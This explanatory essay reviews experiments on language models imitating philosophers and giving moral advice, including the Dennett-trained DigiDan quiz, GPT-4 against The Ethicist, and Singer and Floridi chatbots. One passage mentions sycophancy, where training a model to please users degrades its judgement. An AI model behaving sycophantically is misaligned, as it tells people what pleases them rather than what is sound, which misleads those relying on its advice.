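# Language models as moral philosophers and ethical advisers: what the experiments show

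## What these experiments test and how to read them

Since 2022 philosophers and psychologists have run experiments on how well large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write philosophy and answer moral questions. In one of the two best-known studies, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (*Creating a large language model of a philosopher*, 2023) trained a model on the works of the American philosopher Daniel Dennett. Experts on Dennett then picked his real answer out of a set of five only about half the time. In the other, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (*Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, 2026) compared a model's moral advice with that of The Ethicist, the New York Times column then written by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. Readers who did not know which was which found the model's advice at least as useful.

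Whether these experiments show that language models can now do moral philosophy depends on what the researchers asked their judges to do, and on how far a good paragraph is evidence of philosophical competence. Philosophical competence here means a reliable ability to find, build, criticise and revise arguments, including on unfamiliar questions.

### How a model comes to write like someone

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics" (Millière and Buckner 2024, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*). Training starts with random values for the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its predictions. The program predicts the next token in a stretch of text, then adjusts the parameters so that the token that actually came next becomes a little more likely. After billions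 of such steps, the predictions are very good. To write, the finished model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, the software draws one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats on the longer text.

This procedure doesn't favour true or well-argued continuations over merely likely ones, so developers usually add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People rank alternative answers, a second program learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model towards answers that the second program scores highly. The GPT-3 model in the Dennett experiment hadn't gone through this stage, but GPT-4, the model in the advice experiment, had. Meincke and colleagues were therefore asking people to rate the output of a model that its developers had already tuned to please human raters. This makes high ratings less surprising, though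 it doesn't make them wrong.

Two common ways to make a model write like a particular author are fine-tuning and persona prompts. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters by training it further on a chosen body of text, such as one philosopher's books. Schwitzgebel and colleagues describe the result as a compromise between the model's original habits and the patterns of the new text. A persona prompt is an instruction, for example to answer as Dennett would, which the model processes as more text to continue. It leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model's information about Dennett has to come from its general training, and outsiders usually can't check how much of Dennett's work a commercial model was trained on. A fine-tuned model has processed nearly everything the author wrote, so researchers have to rule out copying.

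Studies don't always fit neatly into these two categories. The Dennett team fine-tuned their model and also prompted it with a bare interview format ending in Dennett's name. Meincke and colleagues did no fine-tuning, but included one of Appiah's replies in the prompt as a sample of his style. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, gave GPT-4 no persona, only the questions, a request to be direct and a length limit.

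### Telling, liking and judging

A study can measure whether judges can tell who wrote an answer, whether readers like it, or whether its reasoning is good. These measures are easy to confuse, and an invented example shows how much their results can differ.

Depending on what a study measures, it can accurately report that a model failed to pass as human, that it beat a human adviser, or that it can't hold an argument together, all from the same reply. Suppose a woman promised her dying aunt that nobody would read the aunt's diaries, and a cousin who is writing a family history now asks for them. A human columnist tells her in three blunt sentences to say no, because she promised and such a promise is meant to hold once the aunt can no longer object. A model writes four warm paragraphs, with a kind word for everyone, and advises her to hand the diaries over because a promise lapses when the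 person who received it dies. Its last paragraph adds that she must respect the aunt's wishes about the burial, since she gave her word. Of a hundred readers, ninety identify the model's reply as machine-written and seventy prefer it. A philosopher who marks both replies for reasoning puts the columnist well ahead, because the model's premise would cancel every deathbed promise and its advice about the burial relies on the opposite premise.

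Telling and liking have come apart in a real experiment too. Aharoni and colleagues showed 286 American adults ten pairs of short passages on why some act was or wasn't wrong. GPT-4 had produced one passage in each pair, and a student in an introductory philosophy course had written the other. Before they knew that a machine was involved, participants rated GPT-4's passages higher on seven of ten qualities, trustworthiness and fairness among them. Once the researchers had told them, 80% identified the machine's passage in more than half of the pairs. Aharoni and colleagues suggest that the machine's perceived superiority may itself have given it away, though participants also pointed to word choice and length. Either way, a model can fail to pass as human without its answers striking anyone as worse. (The human side here was the best of 68 undergraduates' work, which is a much lower bar than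 Appiah.)

Researchers have measured the quality of the reasoning least often. The position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture* (2026) cites a survey by Snoswell and colleagues, who found that only some studies look at a model's justifications. Those studies mostly check surface properties such as consistency, or collect subjective ratings, rather than test whether the reasoning supports the decision.

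### Reading the numbers

In a blind rating, judges score a text without being told whether a person or a model wrote it. This matters because readers choose a model's advice less often once they see the label, as Meincke and colleagues also found. But raters can sometimes still tell that a model wrote the text. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) reports that machine authorship was often obvious, even though the expert raters weren't told the source of each text. In Aharoni's experiment, by contrast, only seven participants guessed without prompting that a machine was the author.

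In a forced choice, the judge must pick one option and can't declare a tie. For example, judges comparing two letters might pick the model's in 57 out of 100 choices. We can then tell which letter they picked more often, but little about how strongly they preferred it, because a slight preference counts as much as a strong one. What the choice measures also depends on the question. "Which is more useful?" measures preference, while "Which did Dennett write?" measures whether judges can identify Dennett's writing, which makes it a discrimination task.

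The chance rate is the average share of correct answers that pure guessing would give, which is 20% with five options and 50% with two. Dennett experts were right about half the time on a five-option test. That is about two and a half times the chance rate, though they still got about half the questions wrong.

Effect size says how large a difference is, as opposed to how sure we can be that there is one. The usual measure is Cohen's d:

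d = (one average − the other average) / standard deviation

The standard deviation is the typical spread of scores around their average. If the model's letters average 5.2 and the columnist's average 5.0, with a standard deviation of 1, then d is 0.2. Psychologists conventionally call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the scores follow a bell curve, a d of 0.2 means that a randomly chosen letter from the model outscores a randomly chosen letter from the columnist about 56 times in 100. At a d of 0.8, this rises to about 71 times in 100.

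In a discrimination task, d is the average score minus the score expected from guessing, divided by the standard deviation. The Dennett experts averaged 5.08 correct answers out of ten, guessing would yield 2, and the standard deviation was 2.16, so d = 3.08 / 2.16 = 1.43. It was 1.34 for readers of a philosophy blog and 0.17 for members of an online survey panel. In the blind ratings of moral advice, the model led Appiah by a d of 0.08. This can't be compared with the experts' 1.43, which measures how well they told two authors apart, because 0.08 measures how much more useful readers found one of two authors. The margin of error on the 0.08 runs from −0.16 to 0.30, so the difference is not significant, but the two may not be equally good, since the data fit either a slight preference for Appiah or a modest one for the model.

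### Performance, competence and the missing answer key

All these numbers describe performance, meaning a model's output, rather than competence, the ability behind it. The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced these terms to distinguish a speaker's knowledge of a language from the use of that knowledge on a given occasion. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) recounts how Haas and colleagues applied the distinction to morality. In their version, as *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) presents it, moral performance is the production of morally acceptable answers, and moral competence is the capacity to produce them for morally appropriate reasons. Acceptable answers don't establish competence, because a model may reproduce the form of moral reasoning from its training text without doing any moral reasoning. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem.

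*Discerning What Matters* (2025), by Kilov and colleagues, draws a comparison with mathematics. A system that perfectly predicted how people answer mathematical questions would reproduce their mistakes, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller, and nobody would call it good at mathematics. In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block imagined an extreme case, a machine that converses like an adult because its makers have stored a suitable reply to everything anyone might say. Millière and Buckner argue that language models do more than retrieve stored text, since the models also blend patterns from their training text into new output. But Millière and Buckner still treat mere retrieval as the hypothesis that the evidence has to refute first. This is one reason it matters that Meincke and colleagues used only letters that the New York Times published after GPT-4's release.

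Good performance on tests is not enough, mostly because nobody can check all of a model's answers. A hospital that wanted a model's help in allocating organs could test it on some hundreds of cases but would then have to trust it on the rest. The Haas paper argues that proof of competence is probably the best evidence for reliable performance at scale, according to an account by the University of Alabama at Birmingham (UAB), where one of the paper's authors works.

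One poor answer is also weak evidence that a model lacks an ability. Cooper and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4, a model from Anthropic, endorsed a bad objection after very little reasoning, but that worked examples in the prompt could get models to reason more thoroughly and avoid some such failures.

In mathematics one could close much of the gap by setting new problems and checking the answers, but philosophy has no agreed answers to check against. Cooper and colleagues define conceptual questions as those that have no accessible true answer or accepted method for finding one, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, raised a related difficulty in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*, an article about the Meincke study and a similar one by Danica Dillion and colleagues.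 He said that ethical dilemmas seldom have straightforwardly right answers, and that a rater who reads quickly may reject a reply to which Appiah gave long thought. Averaging many quick ratings doesn't establish which reply is right.

This largely explains why the experiments test whether readers can tell who wrote a text and which text they prefer. Researchers can score both without settling any philosophical questions, because authorship is on record and readers know what they prefer. Schwitzgebel and colleagues say they chose a discrimination task because philosophical quality is hard to measure. They call the result an "indirect quality measure", reasoning that Dennett writes good philosophy, so text that experts can't distinguish from his is probably good too. That inference is reasonable for a paragraph but shaky for anything longer. Their texts ran to 146 words at most, and they deny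 that the experiment was a Turing test, in which a judge questions the machine at length. They assume that Dennett experts would have reliably spotted the machine in a proper Turing test.

Cooper and colleagues look for a more direct approach. People who disagree about a conclusion can often agree on whether an argument about it is good. For example, utilitarianism says that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. One objection is that the theory breaks down when the amounts of well-being are infinite. If someone has proposed the theory only for finite cases, a utilitarian and an opponent can both see that the objection is nearly irrelevant. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some subjectivity remains.

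### Which models the results are about

The publication dates of these studies can be misleading because models change quickly during the long wait for a journal to publish. The table lists the main studies by the model each one used.

| When | Model | What the researchers compared | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3, fine-tuned | Its answers with Dennett's own | Schwitzgebel and colleagues, published 2023 |
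| 2023 | GPT-4 | Its advice with The Ethicist's | Meincke and colleagues, published 2026 |
| By April 2024 | GPT-4 | Its moral explanations with undergraduates' | Aharoni and colleagues, published 2024 |
| 2024 | GPT-4o | Its advice with The Ethicist's, before 900 online raters | Dillion and colleagues, as Scientific American reports |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4 and others | Their ratings of philosophical critiques with experts' ratings | Cooper and colleagues, manuscript of September 2025 |

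The Meincke paper appeared in March 2026 but covers a model from March 2023. By October 2026, OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, and Anthropic had replaced every model in the table.

Cooper and colleagues found that models' skill at judging arguments broadly followed their general ability, but they give reasons not to assume that newer models will do better. Training a model harder to please its users can make its judgement worse, a fault known as sycophancy. Safety training might also make it less likely to question widely accepted ideas, which philosophers have to do all the time. In their tests, letting a model "think" at length before it answered did not usually improve its scores.

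## Training a model on the works of Daniel Dennett

Dennett was a natural choice because he had written a great deal, much of it about whether machines could think, and was alive to answer questions and comment on the model. Eric Schwitzgebel, a philosopher at the University of California, Riverside, and Anna Strasser, a philosopher in Munich, asked his permission, and he agreed. According to Strasser's *On pitfalls (and advantages) of sophisticated Large Language Models* (2023), Dennett kept the final say over who could use the model and which of its outputs the team could publish. Matthew Crosby, the team's programmer, did the fine-tuning. When he left, Schwitzgebel's son David joined for the write-up. The team called the finished model DigiDan.

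### Practice on Kant and a blog

In *How far can we get in creating a digital replica*, Strasser, Crosby and Schwitzgebel (2022) describe training a pilot model on Kant's works in English translation, mainly to settle technical questions such as how to divide up the text and how many times to run the model through it. They trained another pilot on posts from Schwitzgebel's blog, The Splintered Mind. For both they used Curie, a version of GPT-3 about a tenth the size of the largest one, Davinci.

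In the blog pilot, Crosby paired each title with its post so that the model would continue a new title with a matching post. He ran it through the posts only once or twice. In an appendix to *Two Robot-Generated Splintered Mind Posts* (2021), he explains that too much training on a small body of text damages the model's initial general command of language. The team also wanted new posts in Schwitzgebel's style, not near-copies of old ones.

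The results imitated the style of the source material. Given the title "On Trusting Your Sense of Fun", the model produced two numbered thought experiments, a principle supposedly drawn from them and a wry moment of self-doubt at the end. But the argument fails on a closer reading. In one thought experiment, a good person chooses between a rich country with many murders and a poor country with few. In the other, a silly person chooses between a rich country with no murders and a poor one with many. The post concludes that in both cases anyone who enjoys being good should pick the rich country, even though the good person would then be choosing the country with more murders. Schwitzgebel says this was one of the best two posts out of nine.

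The team again used Curie for the first Dennett models, fine-tuning it on about half of his publications. They removed headers, footnotes and bibliographies by hand, in case these made the output recognisably inhuman. They informally estimated that the better answers were nearly as good as what first-year students might write if asked to describe Dennett's views. Curie without fine-tuning did much worse on the same prompts.

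They also experimented with the temperature, a setting that controls how often the model picks less likely tokens. At low temperatures the answers became more alike and more evasive, with openings such as "There is no easy answer to this question", so they mostly used OpenAI's recommended default.

The model's answers were still inconsistent after the team moved up to Davinci and a fuller set of Dennett's works. The team asked it four times what Dennett would say about whether AI could ever have phenomenal consciousness (roughly, inner felt experience). Two answers amounted to probably yes, and two to no or probably no. Dennett himself thought the phrase misleading even for humans, so a well-informed answer would have been that a machine might be conscious in principle but that the term is misleading. Strasser and colleagues point out that the model gave no such answer in any of the four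 attempts.

### How the quiz worked

For the experiment itself, the team fine-tuned Davinci on 15 books and 269 articles, about three million tokens covering most of Dennett's philosophical writing. They trained it on the full text four times, or for four "epochs", as OpenAI's guidelines suggested.

They then asked Dennett ten questions on topics such as God, consciousness, free will, the self and whether dogs and chimpanzees feel pain. He answered each with a short, sincere paragraph. They gave DigiDan the same questions. Each prompt consisted of the word "Interviewer" and the question, followed by Dennett's name and a colon, and the model continued from there. The prompt did not describe Dennett or ask for his style, so any resemblance to him in the answers had to come from the training and from his name.

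A model that continues text has no set stopping point, so the team needed a rule for length. If Dennett's reply was 60 words long, for example, they cut DigiDan's at the first full stop after word 55. They discarded any output that ended too early or contained the word "Interviewer" or "Dennett". About a third of the outputs failed these tests, so the team needed roughly sixty to get the forty they used. For each question they took the first four that passed, without selecting for quality. They also made all the quotation marks and dashes uniform so that nobody could identify the model's answers by their punctuation.

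This last rule is the experiment's main advantage over most demonstrations of the time, including the team's own blog pilot. The pilot's two posts showed the model at its best, while the Dennett quiz also included its weak answers. Schwitzgebel admits in a footnote to his post *Results* (2022) that he had cut three of the forty answers at the wrong place, and adds that leaving out the affected questions wouldn't materially change the outcome.

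Each question in the quiz came with five answers in random order, one from Dennett and four from DigiDan. Participants picked the answer they thought was Dennett's, then rated how much each of the five sounded like something he might say.

### The scores

Schwitzgebel and colleagues gave the quiz to experts, blog readers, and college graduates recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Dennett or Strasser nominated the experts and contacted them directly, and the blog readers followed a link from The Splintered Mind.

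| Group | People | Average score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts on Dennett | 25 | 5.08 out of 10 | 51% |
| Blog readers | 302 | 4.8 out of 10 | 48% |
| Prolific participants | 98 | 1.20 out of 5 | 24% |

Guessing would give 20%. Before the study, Schwitzgebel and Strasser predicted that the experts would get at least 80%. No expert got all ten right, and only one got nine. With 25 experts, the spread of scores implies a margin of error of about nine percentage points either side of their average, and even the top of that range is well below 80%.

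The experts barely beat the blog readers, which is a little odd, but many of these readers had a strong background in philosophy. Of those who took the quiz, 57% reported a graduate degree in philosophy and 64% had read more than a hundred pages of Dennett. Schwitzgebel also recalled that a tiny number of them got all ten questions right, which no expert did. Beyond a certain point, knowing more about Dennett's work didn't seem to help much, and on at least one question it probably hurt.

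Most of the Prolific participants had presumably never read Dennett, so the team told them that a well-known philosopher had written one answer and that a program trained on his works had produced the others. In effect, their task was instead to find the human. They took only five questions, with a dollar bonus for getting three or more right, and hardly did better than chance. This fits an earlier result by Clark and colleagues, which Strasser describes. Their participants judged whether short stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine, and were right 58% of the time with GPT-2 but only 50%, the chance rate, with GPT-3. The first version of GPTZero, a program for detecting machine-written text, rated all forty of DigiDan's answers as human-like.

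Some of the experts' correct answers must have been luck. Suppose that for each question an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed blindly among the five. Recognition then accounts for

(0.51 − 0.20) / 0.80 ≈ 0.39

or about 39% of the questions. This is arithmetic and not a figure from the study, and the assumption behind it is crude, because someone who half-knows Dennett's views can rule out two answers and guess among three. But it gives a fair idea of how often the experts may really have known. It's a long way from always, and also a long way from never.

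The gap between Dennett and DigiDan was wider in the ratings than the guesses might suggest. Experts rated each answer from 1, "not at all like what Dennett might say", to 5, "exactly like what Dennett might say". In their published paper, Schwitzgebel and colleagues report that DigiDan's answers averaged 2.34, close to the 2 that the scale labels "a little like", while Dennett's own answers averaged only 3.73. (The preliminary figures in *Results* were 2.3 and 3.5.)

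The ratings also measure something slightly different from the guesses, as an anonymous reader pointed out in a comment on *The Computerized Philosopher* (2022), the post that invited people to take the quiz. One of DigiDan's answers on free will referred to *Freedom Evolves* as a book the author was working on, due to appear the next year, but Dennett published it in 2003. A reader who knew this could be certain that the answer wasn't Dennett's 2022 reply and still rate it as exactly like what he might say, because he very likely said it twenty years earlier.

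### Where the experts went wrong, and where they had help

On two of the ten questions, more experts chose one of DigiDan's answers than chose Dennett's. The harder one was whether we could ever build a robot that has beliefs, and whether the "beliefs" of a chess-playing machine are only a convenient fiction compared with ours.

Eleven of the 25 experts chose a DigiDan answer that cited the work of Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, and said that some existing robots already have beliefs and desires. Another eight chose a DigiDan answer that denied that the chess computer has some special inner representation that human beings lack. This was one of the answers that Schwitzgebel had cut at the wrong place, leaving it too long. Only five chose Dennett's own answer, the number expected from guessing. Dennett had written that today's smart machines have no beliefs, because they aren't autonomous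 agents and can't act on any, and that the best way to make a robot with beliefs is still to "have a baby".

The experts had good reasons for their mistake. In the 1970s and 1980s Dennett became famous for the view that to have beliefs is to be something whose behaviour we can predict well by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, an approach he called the intentional stance. The best way to predict a chess computer is to assume that it "believes" its queen is in danger and "wants" to save it, so on this view the computer has beliefs. Dennett also liked to mention Brooks's robots. He became much warier of AI late in life, but far less of his writing reflects that wariness. An expert who reasoned from the published works would therefore rule out the answer that Dennett actually gave.

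In *DigiDan's "Mistake"*, Schwitzgebel (2025) says that DigiDan's answer was arguably truer to Dennett's writings than Dennett's own answer was. Dennett seems to have partly agreed. He told Schwitzgebel that he wished he had added a sentence, because he still thought that chess computers are agents of a very limited sort, whose moves we can predict from the intentional stance. The experts' worst result therefore partly reflects how unusually brief Dennett's answer was.

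DigiDan deserves only limited credit for this. A model fine-tuned on a whole career will tend towards the views that take up the most pages, and here those happened to be the ones the experts knew best. Aaron Zimmerman, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, suggested that Dennett had changed his mind by thinking further, and that a model would have to question itself to do the same. DigiDan had no way to do that. If philosophical competence includes revising one's arguments, Dennett's answer, which departed from his published view, showed more of it than DigiDan's, even though it received fewer votes.

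Eleven experts also chose a machine answer to the free will question, but a much duller one. Dennett argued that by asking the question you show that you can ask for reasons and consider whether they persuade you, which is a kind of freedom you'd hate to lose. He added, "We'd have to institutionalize you." The machine answer that beat his was that the question is huge and complex and that there are different types of freedom, such as not being physically constrained.

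Dennett was a prominent compatibilist, meaning he thought free will could exist even if earlier causes determine everything we do. Compatibilists often begin by distinguishing kinds of freedom, so an expert had reason to find DigiDan's answer plausible. But the question was which kinds of freedom are worth having, and DigiDan's answer ends before addressing that. Dennett's reply was 40 words long, and the length rule cut DigiDan's to about the same length. A longer answer would have had to explain which kinds matter and why, and could have got that wrong.

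Readers' comments on the results suggest that people judged the answers very differently. One ruled out Dennett's real answer because the sentence about institutionalising looked like GPT-3's typical drift into a neighbouring topic. Another thought both of Dennett's punchlines were too clever for a machine and got both questions right. A third complained that Dennett's answers looked "thrown together by a computer". In retrospect, Schwitzgebel thinks DigiDan captured Dennett's content better than his style, and lacked his wit and sparkle. If he is right, judges who relied on the philosophical content were more likely to mistake DigiDan's answers for Dennett's than those who relied on the style.

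On two other questions, the experts had a clue unrelated to philosophy. The questions were about David Chalmers, who works on consciousness, and Jerry Fodor, who worked on the structure of the mind. Dennett knew both philosophers personally and referred to them by their first names, while DigiDan had learned from books and articles, where authors use surnames. The experts gave 39 correct answers out of a possible 50 on these two questions. On the other eight, an average of about 11 of the 25 experts answered each question correctly.

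The experts gave 127 correct answers out of 250. Without those two questions, they got 88 out of 200, or 44%, which falls to 30% after the same correction for guessing (both percentages are calculated from the published counts). Excluding both questions may be too harsh, since some experts would surely have recognised what Dennett thought of Chalmers without the first name. DigiDan's answers also had giveaways, such as the book from 2003, and one blog reader who scored eight out of ten did so partly by ruling out every answer that contained "I think". The 51% therefore reflects a mix of knowledge about Dennett's philosophy, his social habits and GPT-3's typical wording, in proportions that nobody can now work out.

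Other DigiDan answers fooled hardly anyone. Experts gave one of its replies about animal suffering an average likeness of 1.20 on a scale that starts at 1. If all 25 experts rated it, at least twenty must have given it a 1. The same model, prompt format and filter produced both this answer and the ones that beat Dennett. Someone who saw only the robot answer would form a very different opinion of DigiDan from someone who saw only this one, so it matters a lot that the team didn't hand-pick the answers.

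### Was it just copying?

When the team presented its first results, audiences objected that DigiDan might simply have memorized Dennett's sentences during its four passes through his collected works. If so, an expert who chose one of its answers would have been mistaking Dennett for Dennett, as Schwitzgebel (2022) puts it in *GPT-3 Can Talk Like the Philosopher Daniel Dennett Without Parroting His Words*, and the low scores would not be evidence of what the model could compose.

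The team answered this question in two ways. They first added the training texts to the database of Turnitin, a plagiarism checker that many universities use on student essays, and ran DigiDan's answers through it. Turnitin searches for unusual strings of words that two texts share, and is also designed to detect paraphrase. It found 5% similarity overall, when below 10 to 15% is ordinary for honest work, and flagged no passage as similar to the training texts.

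Turnitin doesn't publish its method, so the team also ran a search that anyone could repeat. They looked for every string of six or more words that appeared both in DigiDan's forty answers and in the training texts. They found 21, and only five were longer than six words. The longest was eleven words, most of them from the title of Dennett's book *Intuition Pumps and Other Tools for Thinking*. The rest were nearly all stock phrases that any analytic philosopher might use, such as "there is no such thing as" and "of course it begs the question".

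The plagiarism checks rule out recitation. Even the line about *Freedom Evolves*, which sounds copied from an old web page, isn't in the list of matching strings, so DigiDan seems to have composed an out-of-date announcement in new words. But the checks establish only that the wording was original, not the ideas. The remark about Brooks's robots repeats a point Dennett had already made, using the same example. An imitation is supposed to do that, but a philosopher judging the answer as philosophy would care far more about original thought than original wording. Strasser allows that one could call such borrowing plagiarism, since the model takes ideas from an author without crediting him. Dennett more bluntly called GPT-3 "a sort of automatic plagiarist".

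### Why "experts could not tell" is wrong

Later accounts have tended to overstate the result. Vice magazine reported it in July 2022 under the headline *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, although the article itself was more careful. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, says that GPT-3 can produce texts comparable to those of professional philosophers. It mentions that experts did better than chance, but also treats the non-specialists' difficulty with the quiz as a sign that models can convincingly replicate philosophical reasoning.

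Experts could identify Dennett's answer about half the time, on a test that was harder than it looks. To get a question right, an expert had to prefer Dennett's answer to all four of DigiDan's. If an answer's apparent likeness to Dennett varies along a bell curve, with the same spread for both, judges who pick correctly from five answers 51% of the time would pick correctly from two about 77% of the time. It would be wrong to describe people with that success rate as unable to tell the difference. The 77% is a calculation, since the team didn't run a two-answer version.

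The non-specialists had to guess which of five paragraphs a human had written, and they mostly couldn't. The quiz didn't require them to judge the reasoning, and a reader unfamiliar with the intentional stance couldn't tell whether a paragraph applied it well.

The experts didn't judge reasoning either, which is a deeper problem. The quiz measured likeness to Dennett as a stand-in for quality, but the two can differ. The most popular answer on free will was like Dennett because it repeated a commonplace of his position, but it answered the question poorly. Schwitzgebel's student Bhavya Sharma argues that any replica of a person has to trade fidelity, which means keeping close to what the person wrote, against novelty. The quiz measured only fidelity. If DigiDan had come up with a brilliant new objection to Dennett's theory of consciousness, the experts would have been right to mark it as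 unlike him, and it would have counted as a failure.

The answers were also very short, from 37 to 146 words. That is enough room to state a position and perhaps give one reason for it, but not to answer an objection or maintain a distinction over several pages. The experts also couldn't ask follow-up questions, which probably made it much harder to tell the model's answers from Dennett's. Strasser and colleagues had noted from their pilots that it was fairly easy to expose the model by asking it about its own answers.

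These results concern only one philosopher, Dennett, who suited the method unusually well because he was prolific and defended a recognisable set of views for decades. A philosopher who wrote two difficult books would give a model much less to work with. The quiz also can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed, because every machine answer in it came from the fine-tuned model. The only comparison with a model without fine-tuning was an informal one in the pilot, using the smaller Curie.

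Some features of the design held DigiDan back. A commenter suggested that if an expert had first picked out the best quarter of its answers, the other experts might have done barely better than chance. Schwitzgebel agreed that their scores would probably have dropped, but doubted they would have dropped that far. Strasser expected better models to make even expert judgment unreliable before long. Her main conclusion from the experiment was that people can no longer count on telling machine text from human text. The data support this quite well, since an expert who is right only half the time can't reliably tell an editor whether Dennett wrote something.

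Dennett looked through the machine's answers and told Vice that most were "pretty good", that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong, and that he would sign on to some of the best "without further ado". This is real praise for a program that predicts the next word, but it is for the content of particular answers. One can agree with an answer without supposing that the program holds the view.

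Schwitzgebel and colleagues conclude that DigiDan has no philosophical opinions at all. Whether an imitation could ever be good enough to count as evidence of understanding is a larger question, but DigiDan's conflicting answers on the quiz make their conclusion easy to accept. One answer to the robot question was that some of the robots we have already built have beliefs, while another was that building such a robot would be very difficult and that the speaker didn't know of anybody working on it.

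## Later imitations and original philosophy by newer models

An answer can resemble a philosopher's in its style, in the views it states, or in matching what the philosopher would say about a question they have never addressed. The experts in the Dennett quiz could judge by any of these, and the projects that came after DigiDan mostly did not distinguish them either, although they need different tests. Researchers can test style by hiding the author's name and asking people who know the philosopher's prose, and they can test stated views by comparing the answer with the philosopher's books. Answers to new questions are harder to test because there is nothing to compare them with until the philosopher answers, and the philosopher may later give a different answer.

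### Copying living philosophers

In 2023, *AUTOGEN*, by the bioethicists Mann, Earp and colleagues, fine-tuned GPT-3 on the team's own papers. Three models were each trained on one team member's papers, and a fourth on the papers of all three. The team gave the models the titles and abstracts of real or hypothetical papers and had them draft the introductions. The drafts varied more in quality than ordinary GPT-3's, but many were better in format, style, overall quality and new ideas.

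The comparison with ordinary GPT-3 is useful, since the Dennett quiz didn't include one, but this wasn't a controlled test. The team informally assessed imitations of themselves, which put them in a good position to say whether a draft sounded right. Their claim about new ideas is harder to credit, because an abstract already contains a paper's thesis and usually an outline of its argument, so the model mostly had to expand an idea rather than find one. The greater variation will help someone who generates ten drafts and keeps the best, but may not help someone who uses the first. Ostertag, in *Meaning by Courtesy*, grants that such models can rival experts in readability and coherence, but describes the content of their texts as an illusion.

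Public chatbots of living philosophers followed in 2024. *LuFlot* (Blog of the APA, 2024) introduced a chatbot trained on more than thirty years of writing by Luciano Floridi, who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center. The chatbot was meant mainly for students, and its answers cite the works they draw on. This suits the goal of reporting stated views, because students can look up the passages, but the citations don't show how often the chatbot gets Floridi right.

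The better-known case is Peter Singer, the utilitarian philosopher who wrote *Animal Liberation*. In *Introducing Peter Singer AI*, Singer (2024) presented a chatbot that would put his ideas into conversational form. Nigel Warburton, who tried it for his newspaper column, describes it as trained on Singer's writings and able to answer from his perspective. Its builder had earlier shown Singer a simple prototype, and Singer asked it about the suffering of wild animals. It replied that this was a critical issue and that morally concerned people have a responsibility to reduce such suffering. Singer seemed to think that this matched his views. However, it would also match the views of many other writers on animal ethics, and it doesn't address harder questions such as whether we should stop predators from killing.

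The philosopher Matti Häyry, who knows Singer, interviewed the finished chatbot and found its answers close to what he would expect Singer to say. Singer agreed, and wrote to him, "There is nothing it gets really wrong." Both thought it less confrontational than Singer himself. In BMJ's *Is that what I think like?* (2025), the builder explains that he deliberately designed the persona to be friendly.

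These verdicts are again informal, since both men knew they were reading a chatbot's answers and neither had to pick Singer's real answer out of a set. Singer's approval is still some evidence that the chatbot states his views correctly, because he is about the best judge of that. The chatbot did less well on style, which in Singer's case is hard to separate from the philosophy. In his launch announcement, he says he has tried to challenge readers to rethink their moral responsibilities. A chatbot that avoids confrontation may report all his conclusions accurately without challenging readers in that way.

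*Do philosophers stand in the way of their own philosophy?* (BMJ, 2025) considers the possibility that, on a new question, Singer's published work supports more precaution than he is now willing to accept, and that the chatbot is right about this. Singer doesn't necessarily have the last word, because he is also interpreting his earlier writings and could get them wrong. The people who maintain the chatbot could edit it to match his latest convictions or leave it as a challenge to his views.

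An answer like this could count as a success or a failure, depending on whether the goal is to follow Singer's books or to predict what he would say. Dennett's answer about robots with beliefs raised the same problem. Editing the chatbot whenever Singer disagrees with it would make it more useful to people who want his current opinions, but his agreement would then no longer be evidence that the chatbot can work out what he thinks.

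None of these projects repeated the Dennett quiz, so they can't tell us how much better a newer model would do on it.

### Answering as a physicist or a philosopher

Predicting what a whole profession thinks is easier than predicting what one person thinks, and it allows more statistical analysis. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera (2025), in *Can Machines Philosophize?*, tried this with the debate over scientific realism. Realists hold that successful science describes the world as it really is, including things nobody can see, such as electrons. Instrumentalists hold that theories are tools for predicting what we observe, and that we shouldn't expect them to reveal anything deeper.

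In an earlier survey, Henne and colleagues asked 384 physicists and 151 philosophers of science to rate their agreement with 30 statements, such as "Electrons exist," on a scale from 0 to 100. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera wrote a persona prompt for each of these 535 people and had GPT-3.5-turbo rate the same statements. Each physicist's prompt gave the person's field and years of experience, and included whether their work was more theoretical or experimental and more basic or applied. Each philosopher's prompt gave the position the person had said they held in the debate.

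The model already had each philosopher's stated view and only had to apply it to particular statements, but for the physicists it had to predict philosophical opinions from a job description. The model couldn't have copied the survey results, because OpenAI released it before Henne and colleagues published them.

On average, the model's mean rating for a statement differed from the human mean by 8.4 points for physicists and 8.9 for philosophers. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera conclude that the real and imitated populations hold very similar views, but their realism scores suggest that this overstates the similarity. The score combines agreement with realist statements and disagreement with instrumentalist ones. Real physicists scored 4.3 points higher than real philosophers and 7.7 points higher than the imitation physicists, so the model's error for physicists was larger than the difference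 between the professions. Its imitation physicists scored about 3.4 points lower than the real philosophers, although they were still more realist than its imitation philosophers.

The model's answers were also much less spread out. On many statements the human ratings covered the whole scale or clustered at one end, while the model's formed a bell curve. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera suggest that a human judge would probably fail to tell the two populations apart. That might well be true if the judge saw only the averages, but seeing all the ratings for a statement would provide an obvious clue. The match between a given person and their imitation was also often limited, as Pizzochero and Dellaferrera acknowledge.

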